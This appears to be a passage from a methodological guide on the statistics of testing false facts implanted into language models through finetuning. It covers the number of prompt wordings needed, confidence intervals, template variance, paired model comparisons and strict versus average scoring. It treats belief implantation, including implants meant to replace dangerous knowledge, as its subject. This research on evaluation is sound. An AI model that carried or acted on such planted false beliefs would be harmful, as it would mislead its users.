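Repeated answers to one wording are an extreme case of near-duplicates. In the earlier example, two answers to the same wording have a correlation of 0.09 ÷ 0.21, or 0.43. By the same calculation, 400 answers to 40 wordings are equivalent to about 82 independent answers, which is why they gave roughly the same margin as 81 wordings asked once.

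Some kinds of rewording affect results more than others. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) tested several rewrites of one text-labelling prompt. Swapping in synonyms moved the results about 3 percentage points from the original, a difference that could be due to chance. Turning verbs into nouns moved them 16.5 points. Results with restructured clauses differed from those with the other phrasings by 8 to 28 points. Ten sentence structures should therefore test the cake fact better than one structure with ten sets of synonyms.

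Two wordings that look alike can still produce very different scores. Mizrahi and colleagues found that a single punctuation mark could transform a score. If the test includes several versions of each template, the tester can check how often they agree. If there are too few templates to estimate this, counting each template as one wording is the cautious choice.

### Scores near 0% or 100%

The usual margin is misleading when an implant passes every wording in the test. At a score of 100%, m × (1 − m) is zero, so the formula gives a margin of zero even after two wordings, though two passes don't show that the model will never fail.

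The *Wilson interval* avoids this problem. Instead of measuring a margin outwards from the observed score, it finds all the true averages that could plausibly have produced that score. For n independent wordings and an observed share p, the two ends of the 95% interval are

[p + 1.92/n ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n + 0.96/n²)] ÷ (1 + 3.84/n)

| Result | Usual formula | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 out of 10 | 71% to 109% | 60% to 98% |
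| 10 out of 10 | 100% to 100% | 72% to 100% |
| 38 out of 40 | 88% to 102% | 83% to 99% |
| 40 out of 40 | 100% to 100% | 91% to 100% |

So a model that passes ten out of ten wordings could still fail more than a quarter of all wordings. Likewise, a model that fails all ten could still give the implanted answer to up to 28% of wordings, which matters if the tester is checking that the original model doesn't already hold the fact.

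When the model passes all n wordings, the lower end of the interval is n ÷ (n + 3.84). To support a claim that the model gives the implanted answer to at least 95% of wordings, a tester needs 73 passes without a failure, and a claim of at least 99% needs 381. These numbers matter most when the implant is meant to replace dangerous knowledge.

For a perfect score, n should be the number of wordings, not the number of answers. If the model passes ten wordings ten times each, the hundred passes are strong evidence about those ten wordings but weak evidence about an eleventh. The tester can't estimate the correlation between answers to the same wording from these results, because every answer was a pass. Using n = 10 gives the cautious lower bound of 72%.

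### A pilot

A small trial run can show whether repeating questions is worthwhile and how much the request forms differ, but it needs several answers to each wording. *Interpreting the Interpreter* (2025) used language models to simulate how markets would react to European Central Bank press conferences. It tested 15 rewrites of its prompt on 30 conferences, but collected only one answer for each combination of rewrite and conference. Random variation between answers therefore inflated the apparent effect of the prompt, and the study could give only a lower bound on how reliable its prompts were.

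For one implanted fact, a pilot could go as follows.

1. **Draw about ten wordings at random from the prepared pool.** Ask each one five times at the temperature that the main test will use.
2. **Read the failed replies.** If they contain the implanted answer, fix the grading first. Don't drop a wording because the model failed it.
3. **Estimate the answer-sampling variance.** For each wording, multiply the share of passes by the share of failures. Average the results and multiply by K ÷ (K − 1), which is 5/4 here.
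4. **Estimate the between-wording variance.** Take the variance of the ten shares, dividing by nine instead of ten, and subtract the answer-sampling variance divided by K. If the result is negative, treat it as zero.
5. **Put both figures into the formula for the score's variance** and compare different values of V and K.

Suppose the cake model is asked each of the ten wordings five times and passes 5, 5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 2, 1 and 0 times. Its average score is 70%. The answer-sampling variance is 0.110, which adds 0.022 (0.110 / 5) to the variance of the ten pass rates. That variance is 0.136, so the between-wording variance is 0.136 − 0.022 = 0.114. A margin of ±10 points would take 86 wordings asked once each or 53 asked five times each.

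Ten wordings give only a rough estimate of the between-wording variance, which would fall from 0.114 to 0.060 without the wording that failed all five times. A pilot this small doesn't justify using far fewer than the 97 wordings that cover every case.

*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes a larger pilot for benchmarks, which collects ten answers to each of 100 random questions and uses Miller's rule to choose K, the number of times to repeat each question in the full run. The number of questions in a published benchmark is usually already fixed, but someone writing wordings for a single fact also has to choose how many to write (V).

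### A stopping rule

A tester can add wordings until the score is precise enough, instead of fixing their number in advance. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a guide to testing software tools built on language models, recommends doing an initial set of runs, then adding more until the estimate reaches a chosen precision or the budget runs out. Those runs repeat a fixed prompt, but for an implanted fact, each new run should use a new wording.

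The tester might prepare 100 wordings, shuffle them, and use them in batches of ten. After each batch, the tester calculates the Wilson interval and stops once it is no more than 20 points wide. If the model passes every wording, the tester would stop after 20, with an interval from 84% to 100%. If the model's true average is 70%, the tester would usually need about 80. If the tester used the usual formula instead, a model that passed the first ten wordings would get an interval of zero width, and the test would end there.

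Shuffling the wordings matters because people tend to write the plainest ones first, and a model may find those easiest. If the score combines several request forms, each batch should contain them in the same proportions as the overall score.

The decision to stop must depend on the width of the interval, not on the score. A tester who keeps going until the score rises above 80% will often stop during a lucky run and publish a score that is too high. Answers from the pilot can count towards the total if the tester didn't rewrite or remove any wordings after seeing how the finetuned model did on them.

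### Published question counts

Published tests of implanted facts often use about 40 or 50 questions per fact, and sometimes far fewer. Slocum and colleagues used 40 questions per fact for the two-option test. If the questions were independent and the model answered each one once, a score of 70% would have a margin of ±14 points. A model that got 26 of the 40 right would score 65%, with an interval of 50% to 78%, which is barely distinguishable from guessing.

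Forty questions about an implant may test several claims, with only a few wordings of each. The cake implant contains at least six claims, so 40 questions spread evenly would give each one fewer than seven. Discarding ambiguous answers shrinks the sample further. If 12 of 40 free-text answers are discarded, the margin of error on a score of about 70% grows from ±14 to ±17 points.

The error bars in Slocum and colleagues' charts of how widely models apply implanted facts show how much the facts differ from one another, not how precisely the test measured each one. The charts plot each fact separately, so a reader could easily take a ten-point gap between two facts as real when the questions can't establish that it is.

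The honey replication used 50 questions per test, so its multiple-choice scores of 60% and 48% each have a margin of error of about ±14 points. The difference between those two scores could easily be chance. The difference between 48% and the 78% score on open questions is too large to be explained by chance, unless many of the questions were near-duplicates.

Other tests use fewer questions per fact because they average over many facts. Sutradhar and Roger wrote six to eight questions of each kind for each fact. With that many questions, a score of 70% on a single fact would have a margin of ±32 to ±37 points. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, gave each model up to ten rewordings of each of 222 questions, or 2,131 prompts in all. Ten rewordings are too few for a reliable score on any one question, but they may be plenty for an average over all 222.

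### Tests of whether a set is large enough

Some researchers look for the point where adding prompts stops changing the result. Omar, Jabarin and colleagues (2026) settled on 16 prompts this way in *Generalization Is Stability, Not Accuracy*. The prompts are different questions from TruthfulQA, not 16 wordings of one fact, and each comes with a large set of variations in politeness, spacing, punctuation, capital letters, length and sentence form.

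To choose the number of questions, Omar and colleagues drew random sets of 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128, 500 times for each size. For each set, they calculated how much the model's behaviour changed between the original questions and their variations. They used six measures, including the similarity of the replies, the model's confidence and its hidden states. Five of the six had levelled off by 16 questions. None of them measured the share of correct answers, so the experiment doesn't establish a sample size for a recall score. Omar and colleagues also caution that rare or worst-case failures may need larger samples.

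A levelling curve is a weak test of whether there are enough wordings in any case. For a recall score of 70%, the margin falls from ±45 points with 4 wordings to ±22 with 16, ±11 with 64 and ±8 with 128. On a chart, the curve drops steeply at first and then looks nearly flat, but someone who stopped at the bend, at about 16 wordings, would still have a margin of ±22 points.

Redrawing sets from a small pool can be even more misleading, because the sets contain mostly the same wordings and so their scores agree. If a tester has 40 wordings and repeatedly draws 36 of them, any two sets share at least 32. With an overall score of 70%, nearly all the sets would score within 5 points of their average, while the true margin for 36 wordings is ±15 points.

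Dong, Xu and colleagues show in *Statistical Knowledge Assessment for Large Language Models* (2023) that a steady score can also be poor. They measured knowledge by comparing how probable a model found an answer with and without the relevant subject or relation in the prompt. They had an average of 5.8 templates for each type of fact, plus alternative names for people and things. They varied the number of samples in each estimate on GPT2-XL, a model from 2019.

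More samples reduced the variance of the overall score only slightly, because it was already low. They did more to improve agreement with people who had judged the model's answers to prompts written by other annotators. With fewer than four samples, that agreement was too weak for the results to be reliable. Four was the minimum for that method, which reads probabilities and scores thousands of facts together, so it isn't a recommendation for testing one fact with free-text answers.

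### Choosing a number

The number of wordings a test needs depends on the decision the score will inform. Someone deciding whether to generate more training documents may only need to tell a score of 30% from one of 80%. Showing that an implant almost never fails takes many more wordings, even if the model passes all of them. This comparison assumes that the wordings are independent and that the model answers each one once.

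| Purpose | Wordings |
|---|---|
| Show that the model passes most wordings (at least 72%) | 10, all passed |
| Measure any score to within 20 points | 25 |
| Show that the model passes at least 95% of wordings | 73, all passed |
| Measure any score to within 10 points | 97 |
| Measure any score to within 5 points | 385 |

The number of wordings also depends on how many separate scores the tester wants. A tester who reports direct questions and list entries separately needs enough wordings for each, and the same applies to separate scores for the oven temperature and the butter. A test that averages over many facts can use fewer wordings per fact, but results for the same fact tend to be correlated, and the margin of error has to account for that.

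All these calculations depend on where the wordings came from. If one language model wrote all 97 wordings in the style of a cookery textbook, the margin of ±10 points applies only to textbook-style questions from that model. People typing questions on a phone while baking might get quite different answers, and adding more textbook-style questions would not reveal the difference.

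## Testing many facts and comparing models

Most studies of implanted facts average over several facts, and many use the average to argue that one model or training method is better than another. The formula for a single fact allowed for the choice of wordings and for randomness in the model's answers. With several facts, the choice of facts is another source of error. The facts also often share a *template*, a wording with a gap for the subject, such as "The capital of X is". An awkward template lowers the score of every fact tested with it.

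### More facts can't replace more templates

Suppose a tester asks about F facts with the same V templates and collects one answer for each combination. The variance of the average score is then

(fact variance) ÷ F + (template variance) ÷ V + (remaining variance) ÷ (F × V)

The fact variance is how much facts differ in their average score over all templates. The template variance is how much templates differ in their average score over all facts. The remaining variance comes from some templates suiting some facts better than others, and from randomness in the answers.

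Testing more facts shrinks the first and third terms, but only using more templates shrinks the second. A score from a thousand facts tested with one template therefore still depends on that template's wording, just as a score from asking one wording a thousand times would.

For example, the variance components could be 0.04 for facts, 0.01 for templates and 0.16 for the rest. They add up to 0.21, the variance of a single answer when the average score is 70%. The template component corresponds to a modest standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

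| Facts | Templates | Total answers | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 1 | 24 | 13.5 points | ±27 points |
| 240 | 1 | 240 | 10.4 points | ±20 points |
| Unlimited | 1 | Unlimited | 10.0 points | ±20 points |
| 24 | 10 | 240 | 5.8 points | ±11 points |
| 240 | 10, one for each fact | 240 | 4.3 points | ±8 points |

With 240 answers, testing 24 facts with ten templates each gives a much more stable score than testing 240 facts with one template. The design in the last row is more stable still. It tests each of 240 facts with only one template, and each template covers 24 facts. Implanting that many facts is easy with invented capitals, because one training run can teach a thousand of them. Slocum and colleagues usually implanted one fact at a time, so for a test like theirs, adding templates takes far less work than adding facts.

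A tester can also write separate questions for every fact. In the example, with ten separate wordings for each of the 24 facts, the score would have a standard error of 4.9 points. This works only if the wordings are independent of each other. If one language model writes all 240 questions in the same style, the style can act like a shared template.

The template variance can be far larger than 0.01. In the capitals experiment, the statement-only model's scores varied so much across the eight wordings that their average has a standard error of about 17.5 points, if the wordings are a random sample. Treating all 2,400 answers as independent would give a standard error of 1 point. Testing more capitals would hardly change the 17.5-point error.

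Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, measured this kind of error directly. Their benchmark, BELIEF, has 100 templates for each of 41 types of fact. They drew a prompt at random for each of 24,643 questions, calculated the model's accuracy, and repeated the draw 50,000 times. They call the spread of these accuracies *fluctuation*. Llama 2 7B averaged 34%, with a standard deviation of 3.0 points and a range of 26 points.

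If every question had drawn its template separately, the standard deviation could not have exceeded about 0.3 points. So facts of the same type presumably shared a template in each draw, which would explain why averaging over thousands of facts didn't remove the effect. The range is a poor way to compare tests because it grows with the number of draws. Fifty thousand draws from a normal distribution usually span more than eight standard deviations.

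Psychologists have known about this problem since at least 1973, when Herbert Clark criticised studies that tested people on a few words and then drew conclusions about words in general. The analyses treated the chosen words as if they were the only ones, so recruiting more people made the results look more certain without showing that they held for other words. Judd, Westfall and Kenny made a similar complaint about social psychology in 2012. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) see the same error when researchers take one reply to a prompt as typical of all the replies the model might give.

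### Which facts the score speaks for

The formula is for testers who want to generalize from these 24 facts to similar ones. If the 24 are instead a fixed list of dangerous claims that the implants must replace, the fact variance should be left out of the formula. With ten templates, this lowers the standard error from 5.8 to 4.1 points.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes the same distinction for benchmarks in a 2026 publication, AI 800-3. NIST's *New Report* defines *benchmark accuracy* as performance on the questions in the benchmark, and *generalized accuracy* as performance on the wider supply of similar questions. Generalized accuracy has wider margins of error, so some pairs of the 22 models that NIST tested may differ reliably on the benchmark but not on the wider supply of questions.

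NIST also splits the variation in scores into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. The tested models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning problems, one about tables and one about logical arguments. They were more consistent on each table problem, but their scores varied more from one table problem to another. Asking each question more times would therefore help more on the logic set.

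That split can't isolate the effect of wording if every fact has only one question. A low score could then come from a badly learned fact or an awkward wording, and both would count as a difference between questions. To separate them, the tester has to use the same templates for several facts.

### Using a pilot to plan the test

A grid of F facts and V templates is enough to estimate the three components. The tester subtracts the fact's average and the template's average from each answer's score, then adds back the overall average. The remaining variance is the sum of the squared results divided by (F − 1) × (V − 1). The template variance is the variance of the template averages minus the remaining variance divided by F. The fact variance is the variance of the fact averages minus the remaining variance divided by V.

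Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, extends this to tests with more moving parts.

1. **Run a small pilot that crosses everything that might vary.** This can include questions, prompt wordings, judges, temperatures and repeated runs.
2. **Estimate a variance for each factor and each pair of factors.** A pair matters when, for example, a certain judge is strict about certain questions.
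3. **Project the error of other designs.** Each variance, divided by the number of questions, wordings or judges that would average it out, contributes to the total. The tester can then compare designs by precision and cost without running them.

Messing tried the method on AILuminate, a benchmark in which judges decide whether models' replies are safe. The pilot used 141 replies, three judges and five wordings of the judges' instructions. Differences between judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and disagreements about particular replies accounted for another 16.7%. The wording of the instructions accounted for less than 0.5% on its own, but the interaction between wording and judge accounted for 12.4%, because a change of wording affected some judges differently from others.

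The projections suggested that using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% but require nine times as many judgments. Using all five wordings and repeating everything eight times would cut it by only another 5% and require 120 times as many judgments as the original setup. For implanted facts, this is mainly a reason to test more than one judge. The pilot varied the wording of the judges' instructions but kept the replies they graded the same, so it can't show how much rewording a question changes a tested model's answers.

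Messing's second test is closer to that problem because it varied the prompts given to the tested models. It used 200 questions from the multiple-choice exam MMLU, four wordings and three models, and scored the answers with an answer key instead of a judge. All the terms involving wording together accounted for 2.7% of the variance, and accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across the four wordings.

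The 2.7% depends on the size of the test. With 200 questions and a score of about 85%, the choice of questions gives a standard error of roughly 2.6 points, while scores across the four wordings have a standard deviation below 1 point. The full MMLU test has about 14,000 questions, which would reduce the error from the choice of questions to 0.3 points. If all of them were run with one wording, the wording could then add more error than the choice of questions.

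Messing also tried a fifth wording, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter. Many replies hit the length limit before reaching an answer. Messing excluded this wording because it changed the answer format. Scoring the unfinished replies as wrong would have raised the share of variance due to wording from 2.7% to 70%.

### Why published shares disagree

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *Brittlebench*. They altered questions from eight benchmarks by paraphrasing them, adding typos or padding them with extra characters. These changes accounted for up to half of the variance in a model's results.

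The two studies calculated different shares. Romanou and colleagues counted every case where a model got a question right in one version and wrong in another. Their count includes changes that affect only one question and, because they ran each version once, random variation between runs. Messing measured the error in an average, where many of those changes cancel out.

In the worked example, such figures range from 5% to 92% for the same model and the same questions. Templates account for 5% of the variance of a single answer. All the variation within facts, which is closer to what Romanou and colleagues measured, accounts for 81%. In a score from 240 facts and one template, the template term accounts for 92% of the variance.

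The share of variance explained by the prompt also depends on what the score measures. Haase and colleagues gave 12 models ten prompts that asked for uses of a plastic bottle. The choice of prompt explained 36% of the variance in how original the ideas were, but only 4% of the variance in how many the models listed.

Even after allowing for these differences, wording should matter more for a newly implanted fact than for the knowledge tested by MMLU, because that knowledge usually appeared in many forms in the models' original training data and MMLU lists the possible answers under each question. Romanou and colleagues found that paraphrasing alone, even with the worst paraphrase, lowered average accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks by about 1 point or less for seven of their eight models. The exception was GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, which lost 5.7 points.

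An implanted fact comes from one set of documents, which may use a narrow range of sentence patterns. It often competes with an older answer, and an open question doesn't offer the new answer as an option. The template variance was about 0.25 for the capitals model that trained only on statements, but below 0.0001 in Messing's MMLU test. Large models after SDF probably fall between these values. That range is too wide to rely on a figure from another study, so the pilot has to use the finetuned model.

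### Clustered standard errors

Published results often include the usual standard error, which treats every answer as independent. A *clustered standard error* accounts for the fact that answers to questions in the same group tend to be right or wrong together. Miller recommends it whenever questions come in groups, such as several questions about one passage.

The tester first subtracts the overall average from each answer's score. The tester then adds up these differences within each group, squares each group's total, adds the squares together, takes the square root and divides by the number of questions. When the answers within a group are nearly uncorrelated, their differences mostly cancel, and the result is close to the usual standard error. The standard error is larger when answers in the same group tend to score high or low together, because the group totals are then larger.

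Miller compared the two on three benchmarks, using Anthropic's models.

| Benchmark | What forms a group | Usual standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | Questions about the same passage | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | One maths problem in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | Questions about the same passage | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

MGSM most resembles a test of implanted facts, because translation is an extreme kind of rewording. It has 250 problems, each in ten languages. The ratio of 1.88 implies a correlation of about 0.28 between answers to different versions of the same problem, so the 2,500 questions provide only about as much information as 700 independent ones.

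The worked example uses the same ten templates for each of 24 facts. The usual standard error is 3.0 points, and clustering by fact, the obvious choice, raises it to 4.8. The correct figure is 5.8, because clustering by fact misses the variance from the shared templates.

A tester can account for both kinds of group by adding the squares of the standard errors clustered by fact and by template, subtracting the square of the usual standard error, and taking the square root. This gives 5.6 points in the example, which is close. The result is unreliable with very few templates, and with only one, no formula can recover the missing error because there is no other template to compare.

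### Comparing two models on the same questions

Suppose one cake model scores 70% and another scores 60% on the same 100 questions. Their standard errors are 4.6 and 4.9 points. If the models had answered different questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(4.6² + 4.9²), or 6.7 points. The 10-point gap would then be 1.5 standard errors, less than the 1.96 that testers usually require.

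The models answered the same questions, however, and both probably found some of them easy and others hard. A *paired comparison* removes that shared difficulty. The tester calculates the difference between the models on each question and finds the standard error of those differences. Miller gives an equivalent formula for readers who have only the two standard errors and the correlation between the models' results:

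√(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × correlation × SE₁ × SE₂)

With a correlation of 0.5, this is 4.7 points, and the same gap becomes 2.1 standard errors. The pairing requires no extra answers. A correlation of about 0.5 would look like this:

| | Second model passes | Second model fails |
|---|---|---|
| First model passes | 53 | 17 |
| First model fails | 7 | 23 |

The 76 questions on which the models agree can't show which is better, so the evidence comes from the other 24. The first model answered 17 of these correctly and the second answered the other 7 correctly. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 6% of the time. *evalci*, a software library for comparing evaluation results (Chandrahas, 2026), uses this calculation, an exact test, when two models differ on fewer than 25 questions. By this stricter test, the 10-point gap is borderline, even with pairing.

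Pairing also cancels any effect that a template has on both models equally. If a template suits one model better than the other, pairing can't cancel that advantage and testing more facts doesn't reduce it. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) shows the same kind of limit when judges score replies one at a time, because more questions don't correct a judge's bias towards certain models. On the benchmark MT-Bench, one judge could not reach the usual standard of reliability with any number of questions, even when Anand considered only current judge models.

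The capitals experiment shows that comparing models on one template can be badly misleading. On "The city that is the capital of X is", the statement-only model beat the five-form model by nine points. With 300 facts, that gap is more than three standard errors, so a tester who used only this template would confidently pick the statement-only model. On "- Capital of X:", the statement-only model lost by nearly 98 points. Across all eight wordings, the five-form model led by an average of 28 points, but the standard error of that average is about 16 points if the wordings are a random sample.

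Studies that compare training methods also need several models per method, because two training runs of the same method can produce different models. Jang and colleagues used eight per method. A paired comparison of one model per method shows only which of those two models is better.

Comparing more models also raises the chance of finding a false difference. Six models make 15 pairs, each tested at the usual 5% threshold. Chandrahas's library corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence as the number of pairs grows. Chandrahas applied it to published MMLU scores for nine models, which make 36 pairs. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were too small to be reliable, despite the benchmark's 14,042 questions. Only overall scores were available, so Chandrahas could not compare the models question by question, which might have confirmed some of the three gaps.

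### Rankings that change with the wording

Reversals like the one in the capitals experiment also occur on ordinary benchmarks. Mizrahi and colleagues ranked models separately on each of about 200 paraphrased instructions per task, and the order often changed. On one task, the model T0pp came first with one instruction and ninth with another.

They measured the overall agreement between rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when every instruction produces the same order and close to 0 when the orders have nothing in common. By their standard, agreement was strong on only two of 25 tasks. On ten simple language exercises, W was between 0.27 and 0.54.

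They also found that 15 of the 25 tasks had at least one pair of instructions that ranked the models in mostly opposite orders. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because 200 instructions make nearly 20,000 pairs per task, and the most extreme pair is bound to disagree far more than a typical one. Each score also came from only 100 examples, so some models with similar abilities would have swapped places by chance. Kendall's W is more informative because it uses all the instructions, though chance lowers it too.

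The models in that study date from 2023 or earlier, but newer ones show the same problem. Romanou and colleagues tested models including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and report that a single kind of change to the questions altered the models' ranking in 63% of cases.

Rankings are steadier when the models are far apart and the test covers many subjects. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) ran 15 open models on all 57 subjects of MMLU with 100 templates. Llama 3 70B Instruct came first overall with every template. But within single subjects, the gap between a model's best and worst template was typically around 10 points. An average over 24 implanted facts is more like one subject than the whole exam, especially if the facts have similar documents.

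### Reporting the best of many prompts

If a tester tries many prompts and reports the highest score, that score will be too high even when all the prompts are equally good. Suppose 20 prompts each have a true score of 70%, and the tester measures each on a different set of 40 questions. Each measurement has a standard error of about 7 points, and the highest of 20 independent measurements is on average 1.87 standard errors above the true score. The tester would typically report about 83%. Using the same 40 questions for every prompt reduces this error, because an unusually easy or hard set of questions then tends to shift all the scores together.

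Messing estimated the size of this effect on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two replies. Meta had tested 27 private versions of Llama 4 there before publishing a score for the best. If one judge model with one prompt replaced the human voters, a developer who submitted 27 equally good versions could expect to gain 56 points on the Arena's rating scale by luck. Averaging over three judges and five prompts cut the expected gain to 32 points.

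When prompts differ in quality, the best score can be accurate but misleading about how well a model usually answers. In BELIEF's tests of facts learned during original training, Llama 2 7B recalled 34% of the facts with an average template, 66% with the best template for each type of fact, and 82% with at least one template. The 34% estimates what a user gets from a typical wording, and the 82% is closer to how much the model has stored.

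Slocum and colleagues made this kind of choice when they compared SDF with prompting, which puts the false fact in the model's system prompt. They had a language model write 20 system prompts, each as convincing as possible, and used the one that produced the strongest belief on a test called Context Comparison. Luck in the selection should matter less because they reported results on other tests, but the chosen prompt is still likely to be better than average.

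Slocum and colleagues compared SDF with the best of 20 prompts, which strengthens their finding that SDF holds up better under challenge. Prompting also did well in tests of applying the fact to practical tasks, but that result is for the best of the 20 prompts, not a first attempt. They also tried variations of SDF and model editing and kept the best version of each, so all three methods benefited somewhat from selection.

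A tester who wants to report the best prompt's score can choose the prompt using one set of questions and score it on another. The report should also give the number of prompts tried and their average score.

### Estimating a hundred templates cheaply

Testing every fact with 100 templates takes a lot of compute, but a tester who wants only the average score doesn't need every combination. Spreading the available answers evenly over the facts and templates gives an unbiased average. It is harder to measure how scores vary between templates, for example how the model does on the worst 5% of them. With only two answers per template, a template can score only 0%, 50% or 100%, which makes the differences look much larger than they are.

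Maia Polo and colleagues address this with a method called PromptEval. It gives each template a number for how easy it makes the questions and each question a number for how hard it is. The probability of a correct answer is then

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(template ease − question difficulty))

If a question has difficulty 1, the model should answer it correctly 73% of the time with a template of ease 2 and 27% of the time with a template of ease 0. For a question with difficulty 3, the same templates should give 27% and 5%. PromptEval fits the difficulty and ease values to a small, balanced sample of answers, then predicts the answers the tester didn't collect. It can also use features of the templates, such as punctuation or meaning, so that answers collected with one template inform the estimates for similar ones.

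On MMLU, PromptEval accurately estimated the spread of scores over 100 templates using about as many model answers as it takes to run two templates in full. Estimating scores for the best and worst templates usually took more answers than estimating the middle of the range, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to know how an implant performs on its worst wordings.

Those savings depend on having many questions. An MMLU subject has about 250 questions on average, so two full runs produce about 500 answers. With 24 implanted facts, they produce 48, fewer than one for each of the 100 templates. With a single fact, the method saves little because there are no other facts to learn from.

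PromptEval also assumes that an easier template is easier for every question. Implanted facts could break this assumption. If the cake documents contain recipe cards and the gravity documents don't, a template written as a list entry may work well for cakes and fail for gravity. A template that sounds like everyday advice may bring back the old answer about ovens but have no effect on the answer about an invented capital. In BELIEF, the score rises from 66% with the best template for each type of fact to 82% when success with any template counts, which suggests that different facts favour different templates, even within one type.

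When the assumption fails, PromptEval can predict a moderate score for a combination of fact and template that always fails. A tester can check for this by running a few varied templates on every fact and comparing the results with the predictions. If the prediction errors cluster in certain combinations, such as list entries for scientific facts, the tester needs to test those combinations directly and score them separately.

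## When wordings disagree: measurement noise or shallow belief

Suppose the cake model gives 450°F for 12 of 20 equivalent wordings. One tester might treat 60% as an imprecise measurement of how well the model recalls the fact, and add wordings to reduce the margin of error. Another might treat the eight failures as the main result, because they suggest that the model can recall the fact in some contexts but not others. The formulas for choosing the number of wordings fit the first interpretation, since they treat differences between wordings as error around an average. They don't show whether that average describes how the model behaves.

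### Random failures and patterns

Some disagreement between wordings comes only from randomness in the model's answers. Repeating each wording several times, as in the pilot for a single fact, would reveal this, because different wordings would fail on each repeat.

If the same wordings keep failing, the next step is to look for what they have in common. Suppose ten of the 20 sound like a cookery textbook and ten like a home-baking forum, and the model passes nine of the first kind and three of the second. If style made no difference, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 2% of the time. Adding more wordings of both kinds would make the overall 60% score more precise, but a textbook reader would still get the implanted answer about 90% of the time and a forum user about 30%, so those are the two rates to report. The tester has to choose the groups before seeing the answers,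 because 20 wordings can be sorted in so many ways that one of them will usually look striking.

Averaging is reasonable when the failures seem to have nothing in common, since nobody can predict which new wording will fail. But the failures may share a pattern that is hard to see. In the capitals experiment, the failure on "X's capital is" would have looked arbitrary to anyone who hadn't compared the last words of that wording with the training sentence.

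### Average, strict and any-wording scores

*Same Question, Different Answers* defines and compares three ways to summarise the answers in a test of several facts. The *average score* is the share of correct answers over all wordings. The *strict score* is the share of facts that the model gets right on every wording, and the *any-wording score* is the share it gets right on at least one. Here is a made-up result for five claims in the cake implant, with four wordings each.

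| Claim | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oven at 450°F | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Frozen butter | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Boiling water in the batter | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| A quarter of a cup of vanilla | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Vinegar for a tender crumb | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The model passes 11 of the 20 questions, so the average score is 55%. It passes every wording for only one of the five claims, the oven claim, so the strict score is 20%. It passes at least one wording for four of the claims, so the any-wording score is 80%.

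Real gaps can be nearly as wide. *Same Question, Different Answers* tested 13 models on ordinary benchmark questions, with random sampling turned off so it couldn't cause any of the disagreement. The percentages for two of the models are below.

| Model and benchmark | Original wording | Average | Strict | Any wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3 | 37.4 | 25.0 | 49.2 |
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3 | 73.7 | 58.5 | 85.7 |
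| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 19.8 | 17.4 | 7.6 | 31.0 |
| GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | 56.6 | 55.8 | 40.2 | 72.2 |

The average score across paraphrases stays close to the score on the original wording because gains and losses mostly cancel out. In an extreme case, a small Qwen model scored 16.9% on TruthfulQA both with the original wordings and when each question was scored by its most common result across paraphrases, even though the two methods gave different results on 23% of the questions.

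Bad paraphrases probably explain part of the low strict scores, since a single one can make a model fail a question. Human annotators agreed with the automatic check on 96.9% of the SimpleQA paraphrases they reviewed. If the other 3.1% were faulty and each question had eight paraphrases, about 22% of questions would have at least one bad paraphrase. GPT-4.1 lost about a third of its originally correct answers under the strict rule. Faulty paraphrases could explain much of that loss, but only if they usually led to wrong answers. On a set of maths problems, a substantial gap between the strict and any-wording scores remained even after a stricter check of the paraphrases.

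The average suits predictions of typical use, provided the wordings resemble what users type. The strict score suits an implant that must never fail, such as one meant to replace dangerous knowledge. For such an implant, it also helps to calculate the any-wording score for the *old* answer. The two scores can disagree because an ambiguous reply fails the strict test without revealing the old answer.

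The any-wording score shows whether the model has any trace of the fact. A high any-wording score and a low average suggest that the model stored the fact but often can't retrieve it. Practice with other request forms may then help more than further documents. *Same Question, Different Answers* argues that one correct answer is good evidence of knowledge, because a model is very unlikely to guess a name or a number in free text. That argument works for an invented capital but is weaker for the cake fact, because only a few oven temperatures are plausible. A model that has learned only "hotter than usual" might answer 450°F a quarter of the time, which would give it a 94% chance of doing so at least once in ten wordings.

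Even real traces of knowledge can be hard to use. When seven models wrote their own paraphrases of each SimpleQA question before answering, six of them got more questions right, but GPT-4.1 gained only 2.4 percentage points. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, because it declined to answer much less often.

### More wordings change two of the scores

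Adding wordings makes the average more precise without systematically raising or lowering it. With more wordings, the strict score can only fall and the any-wording score can only rise. The table shows how fast these two scores change if each wording is an independent draw and the model answers it once.

| Wordings per fact | Chance of passing all, if each passes 90% of the time | Chance of passing at least one, if each passes 5% of the time |
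|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 23% |
| 10 | 35% | 40% |
| 20 | 12% | 64% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 92% |

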